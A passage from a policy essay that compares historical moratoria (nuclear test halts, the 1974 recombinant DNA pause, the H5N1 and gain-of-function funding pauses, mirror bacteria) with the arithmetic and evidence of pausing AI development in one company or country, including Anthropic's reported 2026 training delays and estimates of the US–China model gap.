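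The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty that needed no inspectors. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August 1963, prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory, but allows underground tests. Kennedy had also hoped that a test ban would restrain China, but China refused to sign, exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted another 22 atmospheric tests by 1980. France did not sign either and conducted about 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific.

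The treaty ended atmospheric tests by the three countries that had carried out nearly all of them, which considerably benefited public health. It did much less to slow weapons development. Testing moved underground, a form of leakage that the treaty permitted. The United States held nearly 700 underground tests between 1964 and 1992, about two thirds of all its tests.

### A moratorium the United States did not join

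In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States stopped too. Gorbachev extended it several times even though the United States kept testing.

President Ronald Reagan's administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and complained that the Soviet Union had sped up its own tests beforehand. It argued that as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, it had to test them to keep them reliable and to develop new ones. It also wanted to first settle a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arguments over Soviet cheating had kept the Senate from approving the treaty, according to a summary in Arms Control Wonk's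 *The return of nuclear testing?*. Reagan invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion, but the Soviet government declined.

The United States held more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt, and France also continued testing. In December 1986 the Soviet Union warned that it would resume after the first American test of the new year. That test came on 3 February 1987. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February and held 23 tests that year.

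The Soviet moratorium did not persuade the United States to stop testing, but it probably did not harm the Soviet Union much either. The United States held 17 tests in 1985 and 14 in each of the next two years, so it did not speed up to take advantage, and each side already had more than 20,000 warheads. The main difference from 1958 was what the American government wanted. Eisenhower was personally interested in a test ban, and some advisers told him that it would preserve an American lead. Reagan wanted new weapons and saw tests as the way to get them.

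The halt did bring American scientists near the Soviet test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side's scientists would monitor the other's main test site. By July, American seismologists had instruments running in Kazakhstan, within about 200 km of the Semipalatinsk site. They found that the area had little background noise and that its rock carried high-frequency vibrations well, so nearby stations could in principle detect explosions well below a kiloton.

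The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, and when it resumed, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during explosions. The project was therefore better evidence of what monitoring could do than of Soviet willingness to accept it at all times. Still, Gorbachev admitted foreign scientists without a treaty, whereas Khrushchev had refused to let in more than a handful of inspectors. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the 1974 treaty came into force.

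The moratorium also influenced American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union kept to its halt and accepted monitoring. Congress dropped the measure that October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, but a similar one became law in 1992.

### The staggered halts of the 1990s

In its last nuclear test, on 24 October 1990, the Soviet Union exploded eight devices in the Arctic with a total yield of 70 kilotons, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. The Semipalatinsk site closed on 29 August 1991 after protests in Kazakhstan. 456 tests had taken place there, according to the head of the test-ban treaty's organisation in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Gorbachev declared a one-year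 moratorium in October 1991, and Russia later extended it. France suspended its tests in April 1992.

| Nuclear tests | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| United States | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Britain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

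In the United States, Congress imposed the halt against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. A 1992 law stopped tests for nine months. It then allowed at most 15 more before September 1996, when testing would end permanently unless another country was still testing. The last American test was on 23 September 1992. Bill Clinton, who became president the following January, kept extending the halt and carried out none of the 15 permitted tests. Britain had to stop as well, because it tested its weapons in Nevada.

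Here restraint by some countries helped draw in others. Supporters of the American law could point out that Russia and France had already stopped testing, and so could Clinton. People who suggest pausing AI first as a signal to China hope for the same sequence. But the Cold War had also just ended, which made new weapons less urgent for everyone. When Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in 1985, the arms race was still under way, and the United States would have had to give up far more to join him.

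China kept testing. Clinton had warned that he would prepare to resume testing if another country tested, and after a Chinese test in October 1993 he ordered those preparations but held no test. The moratorium thus survived a test by a country with a much smaller programme, whereas the earlier moratorium had not survived the disputes of 1961.

The halts also made a treaty easier to negotiate. In 1995 governments indefinitely extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They did so on the understanding that negotiators would finish a complete test ban by 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). A month later France announced that it would resume testing. It held six tests in the South Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, amid worldwide protests, then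 closed its test site. China held its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day.

According to *30 years later* (Hall, 2026), both countries said they needed final tests before they could stop, which strained the negotiations. The talks ended that August without the required unanimity, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small.

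### Finishing first, and whether a norm formed

Judging by the dates, countries seem to stop testing when they no longer need to. The Soviet Union halted in 1958 right after a record series, all three powers rushed to test that autumn, and France and China signed the comprehensive ban only after completing the tests they wanted. A ban restrains nobody if every country waits to join until it no longer needs to test. Worse, a late starter can catch up while the leaders observe their own moratorium.

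France and China, which had started testing late, gained little ground on the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1990s. Between the last American test and the adoption of the treaty, France held six tests and China eight. China finished with 45, compared with 1,030 for the United States and 715 for the Soviet Union. The other powers tolerated the late tests, and France and China then signed the treaty. Neither has openly tested in the 30 years since. The 1996 deadline probably helped, since each country could finish a limited programme but could not put off the decision indefinitely.

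Countries that never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have also mostly stopped testing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, then declared moratoria that they have kept. North Korea is the only country known to have tested this century, with six explosions between 2006 and 2017. Countries have conducted fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before. The Arms Control Association regards this as evidence of a global norm against testing.

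Self-interest explains some of the restraint. Since 1994 the United States has used supercomputers and laboratory experiments to check that its weapons still work, and it has data from more than a thousand explosions. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) say that renewed American tests would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up. A ban therefore preserves the leader's advantage, as Bethe's panel expected in 1958. Self-interest of this kind does not explain the restraint of India and Pakistan, which tested only a few devices and would have much to learn from more. Their restraint is better evidence that testing has become politically damaging, whether because of a norm or the sanctions that followed their 1998 tests.

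Better seismology has made it harder to cheat unnoticed. Burr and Montford reported that by 2003 monitors could detect explosions above one kiloton in any environment with high probability. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. The United States, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Egypt have not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. The long halt in testing depends mainly on voluntary national moratoria, which any government can end.

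### American statements since October 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons on an "equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, runs American nuclear tests, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant testing nuclear explosives or the missiles that carry them. Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny. Russia replied that it would resume testing only if the United States did so first (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026).

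In February 2026 a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions but said the United States would match Russia and China. TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges* reports that he cited a magnitude 2.75 tremor, recorded in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020, as almost certainly an explosion. China called the allegations "outright lies". In March Yeaw's superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that China had conducted secret tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, which put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He also said the administration had made no decision about its own testing, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.

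Explosions of hundreds of tons are below the one-kiloton level that monitors can detect reliably anywhere. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, explained in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the seismic data from June 2020 are inconclusive. Inspectors cannot visit the Chinese site because the treaty is not in force. The dispute resembles the one in 1958 but concerns much smaller explosions. Even an unproven accusation can now give a government a reason to abandon its moratorium.

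Countries could settle such disputes without the treaty being in force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments. These experiments use nuclear material but stop short of a chain reaction, which visitors could confirm with radiation detectors. The three countries have not agreed to the proposal. The United States is also trying to improve detection from a distance. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to recognise small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026).

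Kimball said in September that the administration had taken no active steps to resume explosive tests in 2026, but that he believed it was still exploring the option. On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That month Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mikhail Ulyanov, said it would be too optimistic to rule out new tests, and repeated that Russia would respond to any American test. The United States had still not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, and Trump had not withdrawn his order.

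## Pauses in genetic and virus research

Biologists have twice paused their own experiments, in 1974 and 2012, and in 1974 they asked colleagues throughout the world to join them. The US government has also twice stopped funding dangerous experiments, in 2014 and 2025. A pause called by scientists can cover laboratories everywhere, but nobody can enforce it. Funders can enforce a pause only on the researchers they fund.

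### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it while multiplying. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory to the public.

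Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined bacterial genes to the DNA of a monkey tumour virus but dropped a plan to put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria. By 1974 other scientists wanted to do that experiment and, according to Time's *Doomsday*, were writing to ask for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Berg was shocked, and a committee he chaired for the National Academy of Sciences decided to ask everyone to stop.

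In a letter that *Science* published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid

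The signatories asked for caution, but not a halt, in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and scientists from around the world to meet early the next year. The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and the meeting would let them discuss whether they had done so. The signatories admitted that they were acting on a possible risk that had not been demonstrated.

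Some Europeans suspected that the moratorium was a trick. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the Zurich biologist Charles Weissmann recalls a colleague complaining that the Americans had interesting first results and would probably go on exploring them while a moratorium kept everyone else out. But when an American described the coming letter at a workshop in Belgium in May 1974, the audience generally agreed with it. Weissmann and 11 colleagues from Western Europe and Israel asked for high-security laboratories in which to do the work. The day after the letter appeared in *Science*, Britain set up its own expert committee, which reported in January 1975 that suitable containment could control the hazards.

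Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account, although many scientists had protested. But Berg was describing his own initiative, and nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim means only that no breach came to light. The claim also can't cover secret work. The Soviet Union was beginning to apply the new genetics to biological weapons at about this time, and outsiders could not know which experiments its military laboratories put off.

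### Why scientists complied

The method was new, and few laboratories had mastered it. Other laboratories depended on these few for plasmids, so the leading scientists often knew who was planning a risky experiment. Any laboratory that went ahead would have wanted to publish, and the journals relied on the same small community to review papers. In the United States, most of these scientists depended on NIH for money. A scientist who broke the moratorium would probably have lost more in reputation and grants than the experiment was worth.

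Complying also required little sacrifice. The list of paused experiments was short and fairly precise, and biologists could continue most of their other work. They expected to wait months rather than years. Berg adds that scientists wanted the research to continue and did not want others to write the rules, which gave them a reason to agree among themselves quickly.

The moratorium put little money at risk, though some people already expected the research to become profitable. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Company representatives attended the international meeting the following February, when researchers already hoped to make insulin in bacteria, according to Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025). But no company was selling a product that depended on the deferred experiments, whereas AI companies already compete for customers with the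 models a pause would affect. Berg doubted in 2004 that scientists could settle newer controversies in the same way, partly because economic self-interest had become common.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 people, nearly a third of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 24 February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

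| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, disinfection, no eating or drinking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| Moderate | Putting animal-virus DNA into bacteria | Lower air pressure inside the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
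| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological harm | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

The meeting's most useful idea was to put the new DNA in weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that an accidental release would matter much less. Some experiments had to wait because scientists were still developing suitable strains. The participants continued to defer a few kinds of experiment altogether: those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those using toxin genes, and those growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

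The worldwide moratorium had lasted seven months, but national rules took longer and soon differed between countries. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Britain's code, published that summer, required stricter physical containment but gave less detail about weakened bacteria. A British national board, which included laboratory workers and members of the public, would decide on experiments case by case. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, had wanted European countries to follow the American guidelines. After comparing the two systems, its advisers left each country to choose.

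In 1977 EMBO's advisers and the French authorities approved an experiment in which Lennart Philipson, a Swede, and Pierre Tiollais, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, put adenovirus DNA into bacteria in a moderate-risk (P3) laboratory. The American rules allowed such experiments only at P4, the highest level. The Asilomar conference had proposed moderate containment for animal-virus DNA in weakened bacteria, so France was keeping fairly close to the original agreement, and the American rules were stricter than that agreement.

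At an NIH hearing that December, a British scientist pointed out that Europeans were already doing studies that Americans could not do. A month later, NIH and EMBO held a workshop in England, where virologists recommended much lower containment for most virus experiments. NIH adopted the recommendations, with a few changes, in December 1978. EMBO's advisers then urged European countries not to keep rules stricter than the American ones, because these would put European biologists at a disadvantage.

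International competition evidently helped to loosen the rules, but biologists had also come to agree that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe. EMBO tested the danger directly by joining DNA from a mouse virus to other DNA and measuring how well it infected mouse cells. None of the combinations was as infectious as the virus's own DNA. NIH did not wait for these results, which EMBO's advisers were citing by February 1980, more than a year after NIH had relaxed its rules. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

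James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine Distillations. But nobody in 1974 knew that the experiments were safe, and a seven-month pause was worth it for the time to think about the risks. The guidelines lasted far longer than the moratorium. NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

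### The bird flu pause of 2012

In late 2011 American officials learned that two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. A government advisory board first recommended publishing the laboratories' two papers without some details, then changed its mind in March 2012 (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

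That January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to stop, for 60 days, any research that could make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals and any experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. As in 1974, the pause covered few kinds of experiment, and a few laboratories did most of them. But Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories had already made the viruses, much as the nuclear powers finished a series of tests before declaring a moratorium, so the pause could prevent only further experiments.

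The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. The researchers extended it so that governments could decide how to regulate the work. In practice, this replaced a common end date with a condition that each country would meet separately. By the autumn, three leading researchers were arguing that some countries had met the condition and others were close. In January 2013, the original signatories and one more declared the pause over.

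The United States did not yet have its rules ready. NIH had discussed a draft framework with influenza researchers from several countries in December 2012 but did not issue it until 21 February 2013. The signatories therefore asked laboratories in the United States, and those abroad that used American money for this work, to keep waiting. Other laboratories could begin about four weeks earlier. This head start was probably too short to make much difference to the science, but it resulted from the condition for restarting, which let each country resume as soon as its own rules were ready.

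### The American funding pause of 2014–17

Several accidents at American government laboratories came to light in 2014. Staff had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a milder bird flu sample with H5N1. The accidents showed that even the best laboratories made serious mistakes, though none involved work to make a virus more dangerous.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, although biologists use the term for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The pause applied to every federal agency. It also covered federally funded experiments of this kind that were already under way, according to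 *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that NIH commissioned.

The Wisconsin study *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* (Ping, 2015) noted that all its experiments had ended before 17 October.

The head of an agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security. NIH's director, Francis Collins, said in December 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had since exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. That was almost half the projects, so either the definition of the paused research included much valuable work or NIH applied the exemption generously.

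Laboratories that used private or foreign money could continue. The government encouraged them to stop but had no power to make them. An agency can attach conditions to its own grants, but as Epstein explains, restricting privately funded research would require a new law or new regulations under an existing one.

The pause was to last until the government had adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. The National Academies held two international meetings, a contractor analysed the risks and benefits, and the advisory board made recommendations in May 2016. The White House published guidance in January 2017, but each department had to set up its own review. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, set up its review in December 2017 and ended the pause for its own grants. No other department did the same, so in principle the pause continued in the other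 departments.

Under the new rules, officials from outside the funding agency would review any experiment likely to create a virus that was highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. They would consider whether such a virus could credibly cause a pandemic, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risks.

Only four proposals went through this review in about seven years. Two were projects the pause had frozen, and the department approved both with changes. It later funded only the less dangerous part of a third proposal and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institution did work that might create such viruses. Several of them may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but if not, most of the work the rules were meant to cover was going ahead without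 review.

### The order of May 2025

A broader American policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines such research more broadly than the 2014 pause did. It covers work on any infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that has any of seven kinds of result, such as making a vaccine less effective or recreating an extinct virus.

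The order also told agencies to stop funding such research in "countries of concern", giving China as its example, and in any country without adequate oversight. They were also to stop funding other biological research in those places if it could threaten public health or security. Institutions that receive American grants must certify that they do not take part in or fund dangerous research abroad that breaks the order. A university therefore cannot move a forbidden experiment to a foreign partner and keep its federal money.

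NIH sent instructions within two days and again in June 2025, and journalists reported in July that it had suspended dozens of studies. The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July, and it turns part of the suspension into a ban with no end date.

| Research | Federal funding |
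|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that might become dangerous in this sense | Allowed after review by an independent body |
| Research in a country of concern, or by listed people or institutions abroad | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the risk and the institution |

The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the independent body, and until 17 November to publish guidance and list the foreign institutions and people of concern. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies issue their guidance and the reviews are running.

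Private research is still mostly outside the rules. The 2025 order called for a strategy on it within 180 days, but the 2026 policy only provides for a working group to explore the options. According to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would require a new law. Institutions that receive federal money must report dangerous research they do with other funds. The government "strongly" encourages everyone else to adopt similar oversight and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal funding later.

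In *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infectious disease experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of gain-of-function experiments, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* because it rules out work like the H5N1 experiments. They disagree about whether making a dangerous virus teaches scientists enough to justify the risk that it escapes.

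### Did the work move abroad?

Opponents of national restrictions often warn that research will move to another country. The adenovirus experiment of 1977 is the clearest evidence that a restriction at home can let foreign scientists go first. But Philipson and Tiollais were Europeans working in Europe, so it does not show that anyone left the United States. A Harvard team did travel to England in 1978 to try to clone the human insulin gene, but it went to comply with the American rules, which required a maximum-security laboratory. The government research centre at Porton Down had one.

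The American funding pause of 2014 also affected some foreign laboratories. It froze a project of Fouchier's in Rotterdam, although he could have looked for European money instead. American officials later approved two of the frozen projects, his and Kawaoka's.

Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology used part of an American grant to combine a bat coronavirus with surface proteins from others, a project that critics of NIH sometimes cite. The pause cannot have driven the project to China, because the grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause. NIH decided that the pause did not cover the work but required the researchers to stop and report it if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH says that the viruses in the project were too different from SARS-CoV-2 to have produced it. The origin of the pandemic virus is still unknown, and knowing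 it would not settle whether American restrictions had moved research abroad.

The evidence that restrictions made scientists leave the United States is weak. To show that they did, someone would have to trace projects that stopped there and restarted elsewhere. Finding more virus research in China after 2014 would not be enough, because Chinese science was growing quickly anyway. The survey of biosafety professionals suggests that nobody has even a reliable count of how much of this work American institutions do. There is better evidence, from the 1970s, that the fear of falling behind led governments to loosen their rules.

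Ending grants to foreign laboratories could also reduce American control over their research. A laboratory that depends on American money may have to stop, but one that finds other funding can continue without American conditions, such as the limit on viral growth in the Wuhan experiments.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria before it becomes possible. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. But it would also find less food it could digest. Nobody has made a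 mirror bacterium, so all of this is inferred from the biology of normal cells.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. They also published a 299-page technical report and estimated that the ability to create these organisms was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Several of the scientists had previously seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research.

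Restraint should be easier with mirror life than it was in 1974 or 2012, because no laboratory has a mirror organism to exploit while others wait, and no company sells one. The biologist John Glass says almost everyone agrees that making mirror life is "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). The American policy of July 2026 already classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund. Further proposals include global rules and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

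It is harder to say which earlier steps scientists should give up. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and most proposals would allow work on them. But a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make such drugs much easier to produce and be a large step towards a living mirror cell. In 1974, scientists could list the experiments they wanted to stop because colleagues were already asking for the materials, but with mirror life, scientists have to decide where to stop years before they know which experiment will matter.

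## Slowing AI in one company or one country

An AI developer that pauses alone has rivals only weeks or months behind it, unlike the biologists who stopped pursuing mirror bacteria. The time it gains depends on the size of its lead and on what those rivals do during the pause.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a leading developer is due to reach a dangerous capability in 24 months, and its nearest follower 8 months later. The danger begins as soon as anyone has the capability, so the earlier date is the one that matters.

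| | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Delay gained | Leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | Month 24 | Month 32 | none | 8 months ahead |
| Leader pauses for 6 months | Month 30 | Month 32 | 6 months | 2 months ahead |
| Leader pauses for 12 months | Month 36 | Month 32 | 8 months | 4 months behind |
| Leader pauses for 12 months, follower a quarter slower meanwhile | Month 36 | Month 35 | 11 months | 1 month behind |
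| Both pause for 12 months | Month 36 | Month 44 | 12 months | 8 months ahead |

If the leader pauses alone, each month of the pause delays the technology's arrival by a month, but only until the leader's lead runs out. After that, the arrival date depends on the follower's progress, and a longer pause only puts the leader further behind. A follower that depends partly on copying the leader's work may slow down too. If it loses a quarter of its speed, it makes nine months of progress during a 12-month pause and arrives three months later than it would have without the pause.

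In general, if the leader pauses for P months with a lead of L months, and the follower loses a share s of its speed during the pause, then

delay = P or L + s × P, whichever is smaller

The leader still arrives first if its pause, P, is shorter than L/(1 − s), where L is its lead and s is the share of its speed the follower loses during the pause. With a lead of 8 months, the limit is 8 months if the follower keeps its full speed and about 10.7 months if it loses a quarter. If the follower could make no progress while the leader paused, pausing alone would delay the capability as much as a joint pause.

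The relevant lead is over the nearest developer that has not paused. If one American company pauses alone, that developer is probably another American company, but if the whole United States pauses, it is a Chinese company.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two limits on the company's work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, by at least six weeks for its next model. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

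Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, is moving more than 100 other employees, and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers.

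Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The lead changes often. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model performance, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If Anthropic were four weeks ahead of its nearest rival and stopped all work for six, the rival would reach the next capability two weeks before Anthropic, and that capability would be delayed by only four weeks.

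But Anthropic did not stop all work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the 42-day delay into its model of AI progress and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. By the model's estimate, 39 or 40 of the 42 days were lost. Calculated in the same way as carbon leakage, that is a rate of 93–95%, compared with an average carbon leakage rate of 14% in manufacturing.

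Here the leakage happens inside a company instead of across a border. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic can use the chips meant for the delayed run for other work. Amodei accepts that this research will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Pretraining has also become a much smaller part of the work. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. Over the same period, the share for post-training, in which developers refine a model after pretraining, would rise from 5% to 55%.

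A delay of two or three days could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks well. A rival that stole the weights would eliminate the company's lead in a day, and the model of AI progress leaves out the benefit of making theft harder.

The 14-day wait does more, if it stays in force throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Amodei also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. Lifland gives these median delays for two milestones:

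| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later |

Researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, so each wait delays research by less than its full length. Suppose a new model would make research one and a half times as fast. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model would do as much as they could in 9.3 days with the new one, so they would lose a little under five days. This loss recurs with every new model, so three such waits would delay research by two weeks. The estimates for the longer wait are generous, since they assume it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. All the estimates are midpoints of wide ranges.

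Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pause had happened, since no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The essay does accept that some delay occurred, because the company disclosed one of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

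Even an honest delay may barely slow a company down. According to *Pause For Thought*, most people in the 2023 debate expected AI companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If they were right, a six-month ban on such runs would have stopped none of them. Outsiders can't tell how much of its six-week delay Anthropic would have spent preparing anyway.

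### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers usually measure the American lead by how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Estimates from 2026 differ on how far Chinese AI models trail American ones and whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that in May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and described a widening gap. The article added that an independent index showed the gap holding steady. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.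 The institute estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models, but Epoch AI has a similar estimate of four months. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. One reason is a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers.

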